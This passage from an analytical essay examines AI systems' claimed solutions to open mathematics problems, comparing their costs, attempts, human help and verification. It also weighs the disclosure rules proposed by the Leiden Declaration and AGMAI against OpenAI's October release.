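| Unit distance, May 2026 | not given | not given | none, according to OpenAI | mathematicians | OpenAI | OpenAI | "a collection" | size of set, prompt, cost |
| Jacobian, July 2026 | not given | not given | not given | routine algebra | not given | not given | not given | nearly everything |
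| Ten results, Aug 2026 | about $2,000 | not given | not given | Lean | OpenAI | OpenAI | not given | failures |
| Navier–Stokes, Sept 2026 | about $6.5 million at list price | one run, 10,000 agents | groups sharing findings | Lean | OpenAI | OpenAI | six Millennium problems and others | full list, prompts |
| 372 results, Oct 2026 | about three Pro hours each | not given | mostly one agent, one prompt | Lean for 42% | OpenAI | OpenAI | about 4,000 | list of failures, most prompts |
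| Astra on First Proof, Oct 2026 | $36 | one each | none added | referees | organisers | nobody | 10 problems | little |
| Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | about $20,000 | one each | public code | Lean | Bloom | Lean | 68 conjectures | little |
| Riemann, Nov 2026 | not given | not given | not given | Lean | Alpöge | Alpöge | one problem | agents, tokens, cost |

In nearly all of these cases, people chose the problems or the list they came from, and had some check on the answers other than the model's own confidence. The cases differ mainly in who controlled the test. Outside organisers and research papers usually list all the problems attempted, while companies announcing their own results mostly don't, with the exception of OpenAI's October release.

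The costs differ by a factor of more than a million, from about $5 for each First Proof problem that Astra solved to about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the cost from a claim that AI solved a research problem.

Several inputs shrank between 2024 and 2026. Experts had to translate the 2024 olympiad problems before AlphaProof could start, but a year later the leading models worked directly from the exam paper. The computing time for a strong olympiad result fell from days to under three hours for all six problems. Prompting also became simpler. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos (February 2026) described using AI on First Proof's first ten problems, two of which they believed they had solved. Their first listed lesson was "One prompt isn't enough." *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math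 problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that a single prompt was enough for most of OpenAI's October results. OpenAI had a stronger model and different problems, but its researchers seem to have needed much less dialogue with the model.

Other inputs grew. Systems went from attempting six olympiad problems to attempting 700 Erdős problems and then about 4,000 open problems. The largest run used 10,000 agents. People now do much of their work after the run rather than before it, because they translate fewer problems but have far more proofs to read.

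### Which conclusion each input affects

A correct proof shows that the whole system, including the software, the computing time and any people who helped, can reach that proof, even if the work was expensive and failed attempts were hidden. One success is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot solve a certain kind of problem. Someone who only wants to know whether the unit distance conjecture is true can ignore the inputs.

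Undisclosed failures matter for claims about reliability. A system may solve the same problem on every attempt and still fail on most problems in the set, as Astra did on FrontierMath Erdős. OpenAI's reruns of the unit distance problem therefore do not show how well its model would do on other problems.

Heavy compute weakens claims about cost and access. In *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, cites an estimate of more than $10 million for Navier–Stokes, compared with the $6.5 million calculated from output tokens. Few university departments could spend either amount on one problem. In a comment on Woit's post, Michael Bussmann compares such runs to experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, which outsiders could not repeat even with a full description.

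But a limited budget can also make a model look weaker than it is. Astra's solution to Erdős problem 571 cost $617, so it counted as a failure in a test with a $300 limit. Another commenter quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who thinks the ceiling for current models is unknown because "it's too expensive to measure". A failure on a small budget is therefore much weaker evidence about what the model could do with more money than about what it can do on that budget.

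Claims about autonomy depend on what people supplied, not just on whether they were present. Jarred Sumner's encouragement to Claude contained no mathematics, while Alpöge brought ideas from his own research. Help and compute can partly replace each other, as Huang and Yang found when they removed their olympiad hints, so a result that took surprisingly little compute may have relied on a good hint from a person.

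The way problems were selected limits what these results show about breadth. AlphaEvolve's record applies to problems for which somebody could write a useful scoring function, and AlphaProof Nexus's applies to statements that volunteers had already put into Lean. The October release is better evidence of breadth because, as Leech and colleagues note, its results cover most broad areas of mathematics. But its 9.3 percent success rate is for OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems, and may not hold for problems that would not have made that list.

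Scaffolding and contamination affect who or what deserves the credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad results depended heavily on the scaffolding around it, so the people who wrote that software deserve part of the credit for a score reported as Gemini's. Contamination weakens the claim that a proof is original, even if the proof is correct and useful.

A single grade would hide these differences. *From Solvers to Research* proposes assessing six kinds of evidence separately: whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, what the checker covered, which resources the system used, whether others can obtain and rerun the material, what people contributed, and how original and important the result is. For example, there is excellent evidence that the Riemann proof is correct, but almost none about the resources used.

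### Arguments for and against discounting

Companies announce successes and rarely list their failures, which is a reason for caution. The usual reply is that mathematicians also choose problems they hope to solve, and journals do not ask them to report failed attempts. One commenter on Woit's post argues that if a mathematician struggled for years and then had the crucial idea while taking out the bins, nobody would demand a reproducible account of it. The commenter adds that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics.

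This reply is good if the claim is about the theorem, but less convincing if the claim is about a model that people may pay to use, because they need to know how often it fails. A person also has time for fewer attempts, and so has fewer failures to leave out. If OpenAI's model spent three hours on each of its 4,000 problems, a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need six years to spend as long on them. Ten famous theorems by one person therefore suggest a high success rate, while ten from a company could be the best of hundreds or thousands of attempts.

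A second reason to discount these results is that the conditions differ from those of a contest or a scientific experiment. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, an article about First Proof, pointed out that none of the earlier tests "were controlled experiments". It added that one recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be a misrepresented literature search.

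That was a fair criticism of the earlier evidence, but First Proof's later rounds and FrontierMath Erdős have since recorded failures and tested systems without human help. Readers can use a controlled result, where one exists, instead of guessing how much to discount a company's announcement. Contest rules are also a poor standard for research, which has no 4.5-hour limit. They matter mainly for comparing a model with a human contestant.

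Critics also argue that the solved problems happen to suit AI. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* divided the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and argued that none had required an extensive new theory. The October release weakens the part about counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent, and most of the rest prove or disprove general statements.

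It is harder to decide whether AI is only recombining known techniques. The October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after others are successively excluded, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the result one "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Recombination can evidently produce results that experts did not expect. Much human research also combines existing methods, so a lack of new theory would distinguish these systems only from the minority of mathematicians who build theories.

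The best argument against discounting results that took repeated attempts is that, if software does both the sampling and the checking, extra attempts use more compute but do not make the result less automatic. The same argument defends parallel thinking at the olympiad.

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, an essay written the day after OpenAI's August release, extends this argument to nearly everything people still do. It predicts that AI will become better than people at choosing problems, organising results into theories and teaching them. Someone who directs the system would then do worse than someone who only gave it a proof checker and paid for the tokens.

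Some evidence supports this. AI models have already ranked the 500 open problems they rated most important, and one prompt was enough for most of the October results. But the Riemann proof drew on a number theorist's ideas in November, and readers found some of the October papers almost impossible to follow. There is also no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a question is worth asking, and the essay's author gives what may be the best counterargument, that training that rewards correct answers might work less well where answers can't be checked automatically.

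### How far falling prices help

If enough paid attempts can solve a problem, a high cost limits who can use the method today but does not make the achievement less real. That cost may also fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes would fall to $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two.

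First Proof offers a rough cost comparison for research mathematics. In May and June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $29 for each problem it solved among the nine that the ProofCouncil team analysed. In October, Astra cost about $5 per solved problem. The cost fell almost sixfold in about five months, compared with the threefold drop that Epoch AI's rate would predict. The two rounds had different problems and marking, so the extra drop may not be real, but there is no sign here that prices for this kind of work are falling unusually slowly.

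Epoch AI's estimate tracks the price of scores that models have already reached, so it doesn't apply to open problems that no model has solved. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, lower prices only reduce the money spent on failed attempts. A stronger model can suddenly make the problem solvable. On FrontierMath Erdős, four models solved nothing with $300 per conjecture, while Astra solved one for $218. An annual rate of decline can't describe that change, because there was no known price for a solution to decline from.

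Repeating an old result is also easier than finding a new one. A model that solves Navier–Stokes for $500,000 in 2027 may have OpenAI's proof in its training data, or at least have information about which answer is correct, so that cost would be a poor guide to the cost of solving the next Millennium problem. Easier problems also tend to be solved first, so the average cost of each newly solved problem could stay the same or rise even if the cost of solving any particular problem fell 13-fold a year.

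The estimate covers computing but not the time people spend reading the results. If an expert needed one week for each of the 722 papers in the October release, one person would take about 14 years to read them all.

### What money can't easily buy

A useful question about claims that AI has become superhuman at research is whether a rival with plenty of money but no specialists could supply the same inputs. It could buy more attempts, more agents and longer runs, and pay for a model to write Lean proofs. It could copy much of the scaffolding, since several groups have published their code. It could also provide encouragement like Sumner's, which required no mathematical training.

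Alpöge was harder to replace with money, because he knew which ideas from a simpler setting might carry over to the Riemann hypothesis. The model might have found those ideas without him at a higher cost, but nobody has published a run without his suggestions. The Riemann proof is therefore not yet good evidence that money alone would have been enough.

Experts must also judge whether a formal statement matches the original question, but good software can greatly reduce their work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a reader can check the translation behind OpenAI's August release by examining 12 Lean statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics. At publication, the repository listed the formalisation as "agent-reviewed". Somebody still had to understand both the statements and their fields to make the final judgement.

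Finding out whether a result is new takes similar knowledge, and for Aletheia's answers it took more effort than checking the proofs. Paying for more readers does not quickly produce more experts in a subject that only a few people understand.

The evidence supports the claim that AI is superhuman at one important part of research, finding proofs for precisely stated problems. AI systems have done this for problems that people had failed to solve for decades, sometimes within hours, and no human mathematician has a comparable record across so many fields. Expert guidance did contribute to some of the most famous examples. A claim about research as a whole would also need evidence that AI can choose good questions, develop useful concepts and explain its results with little human help. These cases provide little evidence about choosing questions, because people almost always supplied the problems.

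### The disclosure rules mathematicians have proposed

Two groups of mathematicians have proposed rules that would fill many of the gaps in the table. A 16-person working group drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) after a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed.

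In their declaration, Alper and colleagues want papers to include a section on the tools and computing resources used. They ask authors to look for the earlier work behind an AI system's ideas, to provide formal proofs where practical and to take full responsibility for correctness. They accept press releases and blog posts as a supplement to peer review, but not as a replacement. They want mathematicians who work with AI companies to follow the same standards. They do not ask authors to report the number of failed attempts, so readers could be unable to calculate a success rate even when a paper complies.

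The working group also wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. Anthropic's practice of naming Claude as an author conflicts with this. So does OpenAI's practice of publishing under the company's name alone, because no specific mathematician then answers for the proof.

OpenAI's August release did better on attribution. According to noze, its repository credits two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing and records that OpenAI contacted their authors. The chapter on Connes's conjecture also acknowledges an independent counterexample that Shuoxing Zhou developed partly with GPT-5.6 Sol.

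The other set of rules comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. OpenAI had approached some of AGMAI's nine members about setting up an external board, but they formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits their public statements.

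AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations on failures and computing, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), go much further than the Leiden Declaration's. If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks. Its more detailed rules are for proofs that nobody at the company understands.

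For each such result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. A company that releases many results together should say how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

OpenAI published its 372 October results one week after these recommendations appeared, and said it had drawn on them.

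| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | internal model, not named |
| Publish the prompts | for 10 of 372 results |
| Summarise the reasoning | for the same 10 |
| Give the time and cost of each result | one average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for 42% of manuscripts |
| Report failures of comparable difficulty | about 4,000 problems tried, but no list of failures |
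| Cite related work and write readable papers | complaints about both; improvements promised |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |

OpenAI said it was considering repositories hosted by the mathematical community. A week was too short to rewrite hundreds of papers, but it presumably already had the prompts and a list of the problems the model had failed to solve. Publishing those would have taken far less work.

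Other cases meet different parts of the rules. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement gives the company's reason for starting the run, its length and its token count, but describes the prompts without reproducing them. Anthropic released detailed transcripts of Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August. For the successful proof in November, it released the Lean files but, as far as is known, no figures for the cost or number of agents. Google DeepMind has published transcripts of Aletheia's prompts and outputs, and its study of 700 Erdős problems includes the failures. FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to meeting the rules on compute and failures.

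Woit had argued for similar disclosure after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He wants mathematicians to borrow a rule from experimental science and require a detailed account of how AI agents reached a result. Other researchers could then adopt the method, settle disputes about who had an idea first, and decide how much credit to give a result that took only the prompt "solve problem X".

Some commenters on Woit's post doubted that publishing the prompts would make results reproducible, since outsiders lack both the internal models and the money. Woit replied that he was more concerned with helping mathematicians understand the new tools. *From Solvers to Research* clarifies the disagreement by separating three tasks: rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the Lean proof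 of the Riemann hypothesis. Only Anthropic can rerun the model that found it, and mathematicians are still working on reconstructing the argument. Publishing the prompts would show how much mathematics people had given the model, even if the model itself remained closed.

AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models, so no result from such a model can satisfy it. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring this central request while using the advisory group to make the October release look legitimate.

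Neither AGMAI nor the Leiden signatories can enforce their rules. One commenter on Woit's post doubted that even a boycott by every academic would much reduce the companies' revenue. In October, after AGMAI had asked for it, OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, but it apparently did not do so in November.
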